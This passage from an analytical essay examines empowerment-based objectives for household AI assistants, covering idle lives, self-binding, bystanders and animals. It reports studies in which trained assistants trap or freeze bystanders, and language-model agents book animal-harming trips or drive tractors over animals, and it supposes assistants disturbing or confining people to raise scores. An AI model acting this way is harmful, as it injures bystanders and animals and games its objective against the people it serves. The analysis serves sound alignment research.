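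Any of these tools would also bring back the guesses about what people want that agency-preserving objectives were designed to avoid. But for someone whose actions no longer affect anything, such evidence may be the only way her earlier choices can still count. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* describes the standard question as what the patient would have decided if they had the capacity to decide. Such evidence cannot help answer that question for the infant, because he has never had that capacity, so his carers can only ask what would be good for him.

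## Contemplative and idle lives and the worth of unused options

The lodger upstairs is fully able to act, unlike the infant or his grandmother. He could cook, go out or call a friend, but he meditates most afternoons. Whether an agency-preserving assistant leaves him in peace depends on the formula its designers choose.

Channel capacity is 3 bits for him, as it is for the adult downstairs, because it depends only on what he could do. Sitting still doesn't lower it. Heitzig and Potham's power metric also counts goals he never pursues, because it relies on a model of how he would act if he had them. Effective empowerment depends on what he actually does, so its result for him is very different.

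### A habit that carries no information

The papers on effective empowerment do not apply it to an inactive person, but doing so takes only two lines:

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s)

H(A | s) = 0 if he always takes the same action in situation s

Here A is his action, s is his present situation and S⁺ is a later one. Mutual information is never negative, so his score is zero, however many options he has. A little variety barely raises the score. If he sits on 99 afternoons in 100 and divides the rest evenly among seven other activities, his score cannot exceed 0.11 bits. A man who chose among the same eight activities at random, with equal probability, could score as much as 3 bits.

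The formula therefore penalises regularity rather than inactivity. A nun who works all day in the kitchen, the garden and the infirmary on a fixed timetable scores zero, while someone who lounges all day but moves unpredictably between the sofa and the hammock scores fairly high.

An assistant with this objective could lock the lodger's door while he meditated, and his score for those hours would stay at zero. It could also gain by disturbing him. If it played the radio so loudly that he gave up and went into the garden on half of all afternoons, and nobody could predict which, his score would rise to 1 bit.

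The result of zero depends on the assistant knowing his habits. The proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* treats a person's goal as unknown and measures information given everything the person has done so far. On the lodger's first afternoon, the assistant could not be sure he would sit, so his action could still carry some information. After several hundred identical afternoons, his action would carry almost none.

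### What the researchers define and what they compute

The training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* matches the paper's definition of effective empowerment. The assistant's reward depends on how much seeing a person's action helps a network recognise later states, and if the lodger's action never varies, seeing it cannot help. The paper's guarantee about average reward doesn't protect him either, because the minimum it sets rises with effective empowerment and is zero for him.

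The paper's explanation of the measure fits him less well. It describes the assistant's aim as increasing the number of futures that a person's actions can bring about, and gives the formula

I = max over a of D(a)

where D(a) is how far the future that follows action a differs from the person's average future. But mutual information is the average of these distances, weighted by π(a), the probability that the person takes each action:

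I = Σ π(a) × D(a)

Leaving the house might lead to the future farthest from the lodger's average future, but he never leaves. All the weight falls on sitting, and the future that follows sitting is his average future, so the distance is zero. The two formulas agree only if he mixes his actions in the way that maximises information, in which case both give channel capacity.

The program that Yang and colleagues used counts the unused key in their example, although their formula does not. From each position, the program tries every first action equally often, has everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and calculates how much information the first action gives about where the person ends up. The simulated people in the study head straight for their goals, but this habit does not affect the score at a given position. Designers who wrote a new program from the published formula could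 end up with an assistant that ignored the lodger's key, although the assistant that Yang and colleagues tested would have counted it.

### What an unused option is worth

Economists have studied why people value options they may never use. In a 1979 paper on the preference for flexibility, David Kreps imagined someone who picks a menu today and chooses from it later. Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. He added that if extra items are worthless alongside one menu, they stay worthless when that menu grows. A person who meets these conditions behaves as if the value of a menu M were

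V(M) = Σ over s of (max over x in M of u(x, s))

where s is a taste the person might turn out to have and u(x, s) is the value of item x to someone with that taste, weighted by how much that taste counts.

Suppose there is a 95% chance that the lodger will want to sit, in which case sitting is worth 10 to him and the garden nothing. There is a 5% chance that he will want the garden, in which case the garden is worth 10 and sitting 2. His menu is worth 10 with both options available and 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6 with the garden door locked. The open door is therefore worth 0.4 to him, although he will probably not use it.

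If he were certain to want to sit, the door would be worth nothing under both Kreps's account and effective empowerment. But Kreps's formula would still give his afternoon a value of 10, and that value would fall sharply if somebody took away his cushion and his quiet. Effective empowerment would stay at zero as long as he sat just as regularly on a hard floor in the noise.

Few people can be that certain of their future tastes. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported in 2013 that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. This is a good reason to keep the garden door unlocked even if the lodger says he will never want to use it.

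Kreps valued options for what a person might get from them. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) asked how to rank menus by freedom of choice alone, and proposed three axioms:

1. Any two menus with a single item offer the same freedom.
2. A menu of two different items offers more freedom than either item alone.
3. Adding the same new item to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

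Together, these axioms imply that menus must be ranked by the number of items on them. Empowerment gives the same ranking when the result of every action is certain.

The third axiom is a problem when options are similar. The first axiom implies that a menu with only the garden offers as much freedom as a menu with only a red cushion. If we add a blue cushion to each menu, the third axiom implies that a choice between the garden and a cushion offers no more freedom than a choice between two cushions. Pattanaik and Xu recognised that their axioms ignored similarity and did not recommend simple counting.

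Sen objected to the first axiom as well. He denied that someone choosing among three dreadful options is as free as someone choosing among three excellent ones. He makes the same complaint about the tenth brand of washing powder, and it applies to any assistant that counts rooms, routes or commands without considering what they are good for.

But Sen thought that options a person doesn't choose can matter too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. They may be equally malnourished, but the first could eat and has decided not to, and Sen thinks any assessment of their lives should reflect that difference. Suppose the lodger fasts for a day with a full kitchen downstairs, while another man has no food at all. If the only choice in question is whether to eat, the lodger has 1 bit of empowerment and the other man has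 none. But if the lodger never wavers, both have zero effective empowerment, so this measure, which some recent assistants use, doesn't distinguish between them.

Counting only good options would also be a mistake. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall argues against Joseph Raz that some people need access to immoral options to have an adequate range of choices. The lodger's fast is similar on a smaller scale. Going down to the kitchen would be wrong by his own standards, but it matters for the fast that he could.

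### Closing options on purpose

Some people deliberately give up options. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* mentions a family that decides to have a child and then has far fewer places to go on holiday. The paper describes this kind of conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment, since nobody wants an assistant that gets in the way of people having children.

Suppose the lodger decides to enter a monastery for the remaining 30 years of his life. He will give away his savings and give up his room, which will cut the number of situations he can reach on a typical afternoon from eight to two. His empowerment will therefore fall from 3 bits to 1. Without discounting, the loss comes to 2 × 30 = 60 bit-years, so an assistant that maximised his empowerment would have a strong reason to obstruct his application.

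The savings and the room account for all of that loss. The vow doesn't change channel capacity, because he can still walk out of the gate. Effective empowerment, by contrast, could fall to zero because he kept the vow and followed the monastery's timetable, even if he still had all his money and nobody ever shut the gate.

Marriage is harder to score. It rules out other partners and often living in other cities, but it also lets two people do things neither could do alone, such as rely on each other through a long illness. An assistant could count these gains only if its description of the world included them. Even then, many couples would not want an assistant's support for their marriage to depend on whether the gains outweighed the losses.

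### When an extra option does harm

In *Is more choice better than less?* (1988), Gerald Dworkin, a different philosopher from Ronald Dworkin, argues that having an option can make someone worse off. A defender of option-maximising might answer that it cannot, since anyone who dislikes an option can ignore it. Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice* sets out this assumption as the one Dworkin rejects.

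Stanners (2017), in *Would the Permitting of Physician Assisted Suicide be a Desirable Extension*, counts seven kinds of harm in Dworkin's argument. One is the effort of deciding. Another is responsibility. Once a woman can end a pregnancy because the foetus has Down's syndrome, other people will hold her responsible for whatever she decides. A third is pressure to conform, as when a man has to fight a duel because other men in his position do.

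The evidence for the first harm is mixed. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 experiments on whether large selections make people choose badly or feel worse, and found an average effect close to zero. The other two harms can occur even when the choice is easy. In *Against the Right to Die*, David Velleman describes Dworkin's example of a night cashier who is better off unable to open the safe, because a cashier who can open it is worth robbing. If a robber comes, opening the safe is the right decision, but the cashier would have been better off without the option.

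One reply is that the power to bind oneself is also an option. The cashier can ask for a time lock and the lodger can take a vow, so an assistant that maximised options would protect their ability to do so. The reply is incomplete, but a person who can bind himself can indeed reach at least one future that is closed to someone who cannot.

For the reply to work, the binding must hold when the person later asks to undo it. If the cashier could cancel the time lock, a robber would make him do so. Liberman makes a related point about vows in *On the Rationality of Vow-Making*. The person who receives a promise can release the person who made it at any time. If a vow were a promise to oneself, the person who made it could therefore release himself whenever he liked, and it would be little help against temptation. An assistant that always gave people back their options would provide the same release.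 It would hand the lodger the whisky key on Friday night even if he had asked it to keep the whisky locked up until Sunday.

The binding must also come before the harm. Velleman points out that an invitation to dinner can put someone in an awkward position, because she can no longer stay away without refusing. Asking her first whether she would like an invitation is just as awkward, so in such cases the only way to spare her is not to ask at all.

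The assistant may discourage a person from binding himself even when he can do so effectively. Suppose the lodger's freedom to take the vow counts as 1 bit for the day he decides, or about 0.003 bit-years. An assistant that adds up his empowerment over time will favour his having that freedom but oppose his using it, because entering the monastery would reduce the total by 60 bit-years. Velleman distinguishes respecting someone's capacity to decide from trying to maximise their options. The reply protects the lodger only if the assistant respects his capacity to decide and accepts his decision once he has made it.

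This does not mean the assistant should help trap him. Liberman regards vows as resolutions with no excuses. Someone who has resolved not to drink for a month may accept champagne from a friend's mother who would otherwise be offended, but someone who has vowed not to drink must refuse it. Because circumstances and values may change, Liberman argues that such a vow can be rational only if it depends on a role the person can leave. A woman who loses her faith in her late twenties should not have to keep a religious vow of abstinence she made as a teenager.

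This would mean that the lodger keeps the rule while he is a monk, but can stop being one. The Catholic Church also requires members of its religious orders to live under temporary vows for at least three years before taking permanent ones. An assistant could reasonably protect the lodger's ability to leave the order, for example by suggesting that he keep enough money for a train ticket and a few months' rent, but it should not keep reminding him that he can leave.

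### What people find in stillness

So far the lodger's afternoons have appeared only as time when he leaves his options unused. People who live as he does usually say they value what they are doing for itself. In the last book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls contemplation the best activity open to human beings. He means thinking about truths one already understands, which is not quite what the lodger does on his cushion, but several of Aristotle's reasons also apply to the lodger. People can contemplate for longer without a break than they can do anything else. Contemplation also needs little equipment, whereas a generous person needs money and a brave one needs power. Aristotle adds that possessions can get in the way of contemplation, so more options might make the lodger's life worse by his own standards.

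Another of Aristotle's reasons conflicts with the information measures. He thinks people love contemplation for its own sake because it produces nothing beyond the activity itself. A formula that scores actions by their influence on later situations gives contemplation no credit for the same reason.

A designer could answer that the lodger does influence his own mind. Settling his attention on his breath and letting it wander are actions with different results, and the original definition of empowerment allows for results that only he can sense. But the assistant would have to detect these actions, and a man in deep concentration looks much the same from the outside as a man who is bored. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* lists the need for access to a person's actions as one of its main limitations, even when those actions are visible.

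Aristotle's contemplatives also depended on other people, including slaves, whose work gave them leisure. A critic could say the same of the lodger if the adult downstairs cooks all his meals. That would be a fair complaint about how the household shares its work, and an assistant that took over the cooking would largely remove it.

The philosopher Brian O'Connor defends a less strenuous way of life in *Idleness* (2018). By idleness O'Connor means activity that follows no guiding purpose and feels free of pressure, which can include drifting, daydreaming and pottering about. The book argues that the best-known philosophical case against idleness is weak because it assumes that people must make something of themselves before their lives are worthy. It does not try to prove that everyone should live idly.

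Kant, one of O'Connor's main opponents, imagined a comfortable man who neglects his talents, and argued that no rational being could will this as a universal law, because talents serve all sorts of possible purposes. Similarly, the argument for empowerment is that abilities are worth having because they help with almost any goal. An idler can agree that abilities are useful in this way and still ask why he should prepare for goals he does not have. He has some reason to, since he may acquire them later, but after a certain point more preparation would use up the time he wanted to spend idling.

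Idleness is also easy to spoil by offering alternatives. Suppose the assistant offers the lodger a walk, a recipe and a language lesson every afternoon, and he declines them all. His channel capacity is at least as high as before, but he now has to refuse three suggestions in order to sit, which he used to do by default. Velleman's dinner guest has the same problem. Once other people see someone as choosing his situation, they can ask him to justify it, and Velleman thinks our culture gives little credit to a life of passivity and dependence. The assistant should therefore keep the lodger's options available without continually offering them.

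### Contentment and resignation

Some people live quietly without having chosen to. Sen argues that deprived people, such as landless labourers and overworked servants, often stop wanting what they cannot expect to get. Philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. If the lodger began to sit all day only after he lost his job and his friends, his contentment might reflect such preferences.

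In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster distinguishes adaptation from deliberately training oneself to want less. The fox in the fable adapts when he decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour, without noticing why he has changed his mind. Stoics and Buddhists train themselves knowingly, as part of a plan for their own character. A lodger who took up meditation to want less therefore differs from the fox, even if both end up wanting very little.

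Elster also suggests a test. If someone could easily have the grapes and still doesn't want them, their being out of reach cannot explain his indifference. So unused options are useful evidence. While the lodger's door is unlocked and he has money and friends to visit, other people have good grounds for believing that he sits because he likes it. If they take those options away because he never used them, they can no longer check whether that is true.

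Channel capacity handles this fairly well. The lodger has 3 bits and an overworked servant with nowhere to go has very few, so an assistant that maximised channel capacity would have more to improve in the servant's life. Effective empowerment is zero for both if each keeps to a strict routine, so an assistant that maximised it would have the same reason to make either of them less predictable.

But channel capacity gives an enclosed nun and a prisoner the same score if each has two rooms and a yard. The differences that matter are how they came to be there and whether they can leave. The nun's freedom to leave her order would affect her score only if the assistant looked far enough ahead to include it. Her decision to enter the convent would not affect it at all, because empowerment counts only actions that start now.

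Elster's test can also mislead in both directions. A woman who has deferred to her husband for 40 years may not use a bank card the day she gets one, and her hesitation would not prove that she never wanted money of her own. An observer who finds passive lives hard to understand, on the other hand, may see resignation wherever someone is content with little. An assistant unsure about the lodger could ensure that he had a way out, and company if he wanted it, then wait some months before concluding anything from whether he used them.

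## Animals, bystanders and the choice of whose agency counts

An assistant can score the lodger's agency only if its designers have already put him on the list of beings to score. Most of the proposals list either a single user or all humans, which leaves out the dog and sometimes the infant.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* includes the choice of whom to empower in its discussion of safety risks. Its method assumes a single human, or equivalently treats everyone except the assistant as one agent. Designers could easily restrict it to one chosen person, and the paper urges care in that choice because power has been so unequal in the past. They could also reverse a sign in the formula to make an assistant that reduces someone's empowerment, such as a political opponent's.

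Treating everyone as one agent includes the dog only if the sensors track what it does, because the method has to observe actions. If the sensors follow only people, the method treats the dog as part of the surroundings.

### How helping one person can disempower another

Yang and colleagues measured what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves somebody else. They define bystander disempowerment as

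D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is the bystander's effective empowerment added up over time, with later moments counting for less. If D is above zero, the bystander has less influence than it would have had around an assistant that acted at random. Relative reachability, the side-effect penalty for lost states, could miss such a loss, just as it would barely register the locking of the grandmother's bedroom.

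The paper proves a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose the trained assistant takes actions that help the user and hurt the bystander η more times than the random one would. Each costs the bystander at least δ, and everything else the assistant does differently gains the bystander at most ε. Then D is above zero whenever

η × δ > ε

If the assistant shuts a door ten extra times and the infant loses 0.05 bits each time, he loses overall unless he gains at least half a bit elsewhere. The proof does little more than add up gains and losses, but it shows that the assistant can do this harm without a hostile aim.

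To see how often it happens, the researchers built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. A user and a bystander share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each heads for a goal square, earns a point on arrival and then gets a new goal. The researchers generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained every assistant in two ways, either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander lost empowerment in the following share of layouts:

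| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The objective mattered a great deal for the stronger assistants but made no significant difference for the two weaker ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would wander at random when it estimated the user's future, so it had less reason to stop the wandering.

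The worst cases differed. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes to form a narrow gap and stood in it. A third left the bystander shut in a corner because the user never had a goal there. This last case counts as disempowerment only because the baseline is an assistant that moves boxes at random and will sometimes free the bystander. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, leaving the box in place would not count as disempowerment.

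The percentages are a poor guide to how often this would happen in real homes, because the program that generated the layouts always hemmed the user in with boxes at the start, and the empowerment estimates covered only the next three steps. The comparison between objectives is more informative because both were tested on the same layouts.

An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 layouts in which each player needed a key to enter its goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less. The researchers weighted the two equally and note that there is no agreement on who should come first.

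### Bystanders who cannot step aside

The simulated bystanders were capable agents that planned the shortest route to their goals and could move as freely as the user. An infant in a cot cannot move freely, and a dog can move about but cannot open doors.

Some of the harms carry over directly to animals and small children. An assistant that parks a trolley in the hall to keep the kitchen clear for the adult may cut the dog off from its water. A playpen works much like freezing, and an assistant that infers the adult's goal has a reason to suggest one whenever a crawling child gets in her way, while an assistant that expects unpredictable movement can plan around him. Random wandering describes a toddler better than an adult, so the empowerment objective might even keep its advantage in a nursery.

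The remedy works less well here. Suppose the assistant closes the nursery door so that the infant's mother can work in quiet, and nobody can hear him any more. He loses all the control he had, which is 0.11 bits. If leaving the door open would take away one of his mother's eight options, she would lose log₂ 8 − log₂ 7, or 0.19 bits. An assistant that maximized a joint objective with equal weights would therefore close the door.

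The definition also doesn't cover neglect. If the assistant stops filling the dog's bowl, the dog goes hungry but doesn't immediately lose any control.

In Yang and colleagues' simulation, the bystanders did not learn to respond to the assistant. An adult who kept finding the hall blocked would complain or move the trolley, so the simulation may exaggerate the harm to adults. It is probably more accurate for an infant, who can do neither.

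### Four rules for who counts

Suppose the household also keeps a hen and a goldfish, and still has the robot vacuum cleaner that can choose among 64 places to go. A humans-only formula such as Heitzig and Potham's leaves out all three. If roast hen became the adult's ninth option for the evening, she would gain 0.17 bits and the formula would subtract nothing for the hen's death. The hen could still get some protection if the list of human goals included having a live hen in the garden, but only because a person might want it there.

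Cannell has suggested a much broader rule, which is to empower any agency in the world, weighted roughly by the observed evidence for it. Suppose the evidence gives the hen a weight of 0.9, the fish 0.6 and the vacuum 0.5. The assistant can either let the vacuum onto a second floor, which doubles the places it can reach, or give the hen a fifth place to go when it already has four:

Vacuum: 0.5 × log₂(128/64) = 0.5 bits

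Hen: 0.9 × log₂(5/4) = 0.29 bits

The assistant lets the vacuum go upstairs. Cannell believes human altruism works similarly, and that children sometimes feel real empathy for inanimate objects because they model the objects as agents. He may be right about the psychology, but most people would think a child who pitied a vacuum cleaner was mistaken.

The weights would also depend on who judged the evidence. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) asked three small language models to rate how much of a mind various things have. The models gave animals an average of 4.04 out of 10, while 500 people gave them 6.25. For technology the two averages were almost identical, at 1.88 and 1.86. An assistant that took its weights from such a model would therefore give animals less weight than one that used the people's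 ratings, but would give technology about the same.

A third rule counts any being with choices, whether or not it feels anything. Pumo defends this rule in *A Framework for Agency Utilitarianism*, from an openly speculative series on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objection is that each cell in a human body has a little agency of its own. If agency simply added up, someone could take a person apart, keep every cell alive in its own box, and lose no agency. Pumo answers that agency grows with the connections between parts, so no number of boxed cells could equal a person, or even a plant.

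This protects people from being outnumbered by their cells, but it ranks beings by what they can do. Pumo would save the more intelligent of two beings, other things being equal, because it opens more possibilities for everyone. That puts the adult ahead of both her mother and the hen. Pumo also gives less weight to beings that are easy to copy, so a mass-produced vacuum would count for almost nothing. The last fish of a rare species would count for more than a common goldfish.

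The fourth rule counts every sentient being, for the reasons Bentham and Singer gave. Moret (2023) applies it to a proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, under which a superintelligent AI would do what humans would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Moret's version would also include animals and any digital minds that turn out to be sentient, since the AI's behaviour would affect them too.

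| Who counts | Hen | Fish | Robot vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | No | No | No |
| Any agent, weighted by evidence | Yes, with a high weight | Yes, with a lower weight | Yes, perhaps not far behind the fish |
| Any being with choices | Yes, but after more intelligent beings | Yes, and more if it is rare | Barely, since a factory can make another |
| Any sentient being | Yes | Probably, though some dispute it | No, unless it can feel |

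Selecting beings by sentience gives the most sensible of the four lists, but it only determines who is counted. An assistant that then measured each being's control would count the hen but still ignore its broken toe, as it ignored the infant's earache.

A longer list also changes how the formulas behave. Suppose the household has 20 hens with 1 bit each, and its assistant uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with ξ = 1. Each hen contributes ½ to the sum the assistant tries to shrink, and the adult, with 3 bits, contributes 1/8. An extra bit for any one hen shrinks the sum four times as much as an extra bit for the adult, so the assistant would spend most of its day on the hens. Designers who found this absurd would have to give the hens less weight, and the formula doesn't specify how much less.

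### Animals as dependants with agency of their own

In *Justice for Animals* (2023), Nussbaum extends the capability approach to all sentient animals. She argues that each should have the chance to live the kind of life characteristic of its species, up to a reasonable threshold. For a hen, this would plausibly include scratching for food, dust bathing, nesting and being with other hens. A cage with eight levers, each lighting a different lamp, would give her 3 bits of empowerment without letting her do any of these things.

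A standard for what is normal in an animal depends on which animals it is based on. Breeders have produced hens that lay so many eggs that their bones weaken, and an assistant that took those hens as typical would find nothing wrong with them.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that animals' political status should depend on their relationships with people. Domesticated animals would be citizens of the societies that bred them, and wild animals would have something like sovereignty over their own territory. Animals that live among people without being domesticated, such as urban foxes and pigeons, would be residents with fewer claims on others and fewer duties than citizens.

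Donaldson and Kymlicka use dependent agency, an idea from disability theory, to answer the objection that citizenship seems to require more agency than a dog has. A person with a severe cognitive disability may have clear preferences but need someone who knows her well to interpret them and help her act on them. Donaldson and Kymlicka think domesticated animals can take part in shared life in the same way.

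Empowerment captures some of this. If nobody understands why the dog is standing at the garden door, standing there achieves nothing. If the assistant opens the door whenever the dog stands there, and only then, the dog has 1 bit of control over going out. An empowerment objective therefore rewards the assistant for learning the dog's signals, whereas an assistant with an objective based only on exercise might simply let the dog out at eight and five.

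But dependent agency is also a reason to doubt any score that an observer assigns before building such a relationship. A hen, like a person who at first seems unresponsive, may seem to have few preferences only because nobody responds to her.

### When one animal's options cost another its life

Once wild animals are on the list, their interests conflict in ways that a fixed amount of help cannot resolve. Suppose a fox has 3 bits for a year and eats 1,000 voles in that time. Each vole would otherwise have had 1 bit for another three months. The totals are

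Fox: 3 × 1 = 3 bit-years

Voles: 1,000 × 0.25 = 250 bit-years

An assistant that added these up would stop the fox from hunting, even if the fox starved. Giving extra weight to the weakest would favour the voles even more. But without foxes, the voles might multiply until they ran out of food, so including their descendants in the sum could change the result.

People's options compete with animals' in a similar way. Suppose a new road would cut a hedgehog's range in half, a loss of 1 bit, and give each of 1,000 drivers one more destination in addition to the 1,000 they already have. Each driver would gain about 0.0014 bits, too little to notice, but together they would gain 1.4 bits, so the assistant would build the road.

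Nussbaum doesn't accept that predation is good merely because it is natural. In *Frontiers of Justice*, she describes a zoo that gave its tiger a heavy ball on a rope in place of live prey, so the tiger could use its hunting abilities without killing anything. This works in a zoo, where keepers also supply the meat, but nobody could do it for all wild predators. Donaldson and Kymlicka would mostly leave wild animal communities to live in their own way, though they allow help that does not undermine the animals' independence.

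Designers disagree at least as much. *What would an animal aligned AI be aligned to*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists possible aims, from broad principles such as compassion to using genetic technology to abolish suffering in wild animals. The post predicts that readers will become less certain as the aims become more specific. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) calls for AI to support "human and ecological flourishing", but an ecosystem can flourish while most of the young animals in it die within weeks.

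The household's assistant can avoid most of this uncertainty. It should shut the henhouse at night, because the hens depend on the household and cannot escape the fox. That duty comes from the household's relationship with the hens, so it does not commit the assistant to managing all the county's foxes.

### What AI research and language models do about animals

AI ethics has rarely considered animals. Singer and Tse (2023), in *Including animals in ethics applied to AI*, found no discussion of animals in 77 university courses. They found some in 7 of more than 200 papers and books, and in one of 72 statements of principle, from the Serbian government. The welfare of still hypothetical conscious machines came up far more often.

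Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, make the same complaint about alignment methods, which aim to make AI systems follow human intentions, preferences or values. They argue that people should prevent harm to animals when they can do so without significant sacrifice, and that AI systems should therefore have at least a basic level of concern for animal welfare. This is a modest demand, which would stop an assistant from trapping the dog in the hall for a trivial gain but would not settle what to do about the road. According to Moret's *Research* page, the same group argues in a 2026 reply to two critics that designers should go beyond basic concern as this becomes feasible and desirable.

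Language models now act on people's behalf, so researchers can test what they do as well as what they write. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by asking them to book trips for enthusiastic customers who never mentioned animals. In Seville, for example, the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Picking at random would have avoided harm to animals 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models between 19% and 40%.

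The comparison with chance is harsh, because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request. A model that ignored animals and only served the customer would score well below 65%. Nobody has measured what human travel agents would book. When the researchers told the models they worked for a company that cared about people, animals and places, scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

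The models avoided a swim with dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 trips, they avoided an activity more often when more of the public discussion about it concerned animal welfare (a correlation of 0.58). Thirteen trips are too few to be sure, but the pattern suggests that how well the models protected an animal depended partly on how much bad publicity the activity had received. All the trips involved mammals or birds. The researchers left out fish because their sentience is more contested, so even this test depended on a choice about which animals to count.

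*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated cornfield. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, usually for 2 extra units out of about 200. The instructions said that the team's score would depend on its harvest, teamwork and morality, but didn't define morality or mention animals.

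The models drove over between 0.4% and 98.8% of the animals they encountered. They almost never hit rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they could use the controls. GPT-5.6 Terra killed 3 animals in 712 encounters and still brought in the most corn. When the researchers removed morality from the instructions, the six models that reasoned before answering drove over between 85% and 100% of the animals. Five of those six had driven over fewer than 6% before the change.

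Concern for animals may have had little to do with some of the models' restraint. GPT-5.6 Sol steered around hay bales as carefully as it did around pigs. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, which suggests that they spared farm animals partly because the animals were somebody's property. Earlier research on what models write found the opposite bias, with models more willing to justify harm to farmed animals. The tractors and animals were also imaginary, and some models wrote that they were playing a game.

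Still, the results suggest that these models do not consistently treat animals as if they count. Adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%. A household assistant would have many pages of such instructions about boilers and door locks. The rate fell below 1% in the two models that were told their treatment of animals affected their score. Designers who want the dog to count should therefore name it in the objective rather than rely on a general instruction to behave morally.

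## Whether agency should be the whole objective or one part of it

Designers can name the dog in an assistant's objective, and they can also add other aims. Most of the failures so far came from assistants that only maximise control. An assistant could instead treat control as a minimum it must preserve while it pursues something else, or as one good to weigh against welfare. Assistants with these different objectives would treat the household very differently.

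### Control as the only aim

An assistant that maximises control leaves the infant's earache alone unless the illness threatens what he can do. What it does about the grandmother's garden door depends on how far ahead it looks. If it considers only this evening, it leaves the door open. But suppose it adds up her control over the three years she has left, at 1 bit throughout, and an open door adds another bit for four hours. Three years contain 26,280 hours, so locking the door scores better once the chance of a fatal fall exceeds

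4 / 26,280 = about 1 in 6,600

An assistant meant to protect her freedom would therefore lock her in on every evening that carried this very small risk.

The lodger does little better. If the objective is channel capacity, the assistant has no reason either to disturb him or to keep quiet, because he can do the same eight things with a radio blaring downstairs. If the objective is effective empowerment, the assistant gains by disturbing him.

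### Control as a floor

Heitzig and Potham mention that an assistant could use their measure of long-term power as a constraint while it optimised something else. The constraint might be that power must never decline over time, or never fall below its starting value. They warn that sometimes no action will satisfy such a constraint.

If the other aim is welfare, this design handles the three cases well. The infant gets his painkiller because it doesn't change how much control he has. The lodger gets his quiet because noise makes him less content. The garden door stays open, so the assistant has to look after the grandmother in other ways, such as bringing her coat, lighting the path and telling her daughter.

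The difficulties are in how the floor is defined. Heitzig and Potham's measure pools everyone's power, so large enough gains to other people can offset one person's loss. A separate floor for each person prevents this, but the floors can then conflict. If an assistant closes the nursery door, it takes away the infant's control, but if it leaves the door open, it takes away one of his mother's options. An assistant that may not reduce either person's power is therefore allowed to do neither.

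The grandmother's control will also decline whatever the assistant does. Designers could account for this by comparing each action with doing nothing, as side-effect penalties do. But the strong painkiller would still breach her floor when she is dying, because without it she could press her two buttons for a little longer. She would need to be able to waive the floor, and someone would need the authority to waive it for her once she could not. Nussbaum's thresholds avoid part of this problem because they cover comfort as well as control.

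The floor should also apply only to the assistant's own actions. If it applied to everything that happened, the assistant would have to try to stop the lodger from giving away his savings to enter a monastery.

### Weighing control against welfare

The third design adds the two together:

Score = welfare + λ × control

Here λ is the number of points of welfare that one bit of control is worth. With some invented figures, the household's decisions look like this:

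| What the assistant could do | Welfare gained | Control given up | It does so if λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the infant's painkiller instead of unlocking the spare room | 6 | 1 bit | below 6 |
| Support the strong painkiller for the dying grandmother | 5 | 1 bit | below 5 |
| Lock the garden door on a cold evening | 2 | 1 bit | below 2 |
| Keep the radio off while the lodger meditates | 3 | none | any value |

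Any λ between 2 and 5 gives the answers most people would want. The infant and the grandmother get relief, the door stays unlocked, and the lodger gets his quiet. The design also takes into account how much is at stake. If the path is icy and locking the door would gain 8 points, the assistant locks it. A strict floor would let her walk out.

But a sum lets other people's convenience count against her. Suppose that on the ordinary cold evening her daughter and the lodger would each gain 2 points from not having to listen out for her. Locking the door now gains 6 points in total, and the assistant locks it at every λ in the acceptable range. A floor would prevent this. The most defensible rule probably combines the two, so that the assistant may not confine anyone for comfort or convenience but may delay her briefly when the danger is serious and immediate.

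The mixture of power and learned goals that Heitzig and Potham suggest as a compromise would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by what the assistant believes a person wants:

I = log₂ Σ q(g) × C(g)^ζ

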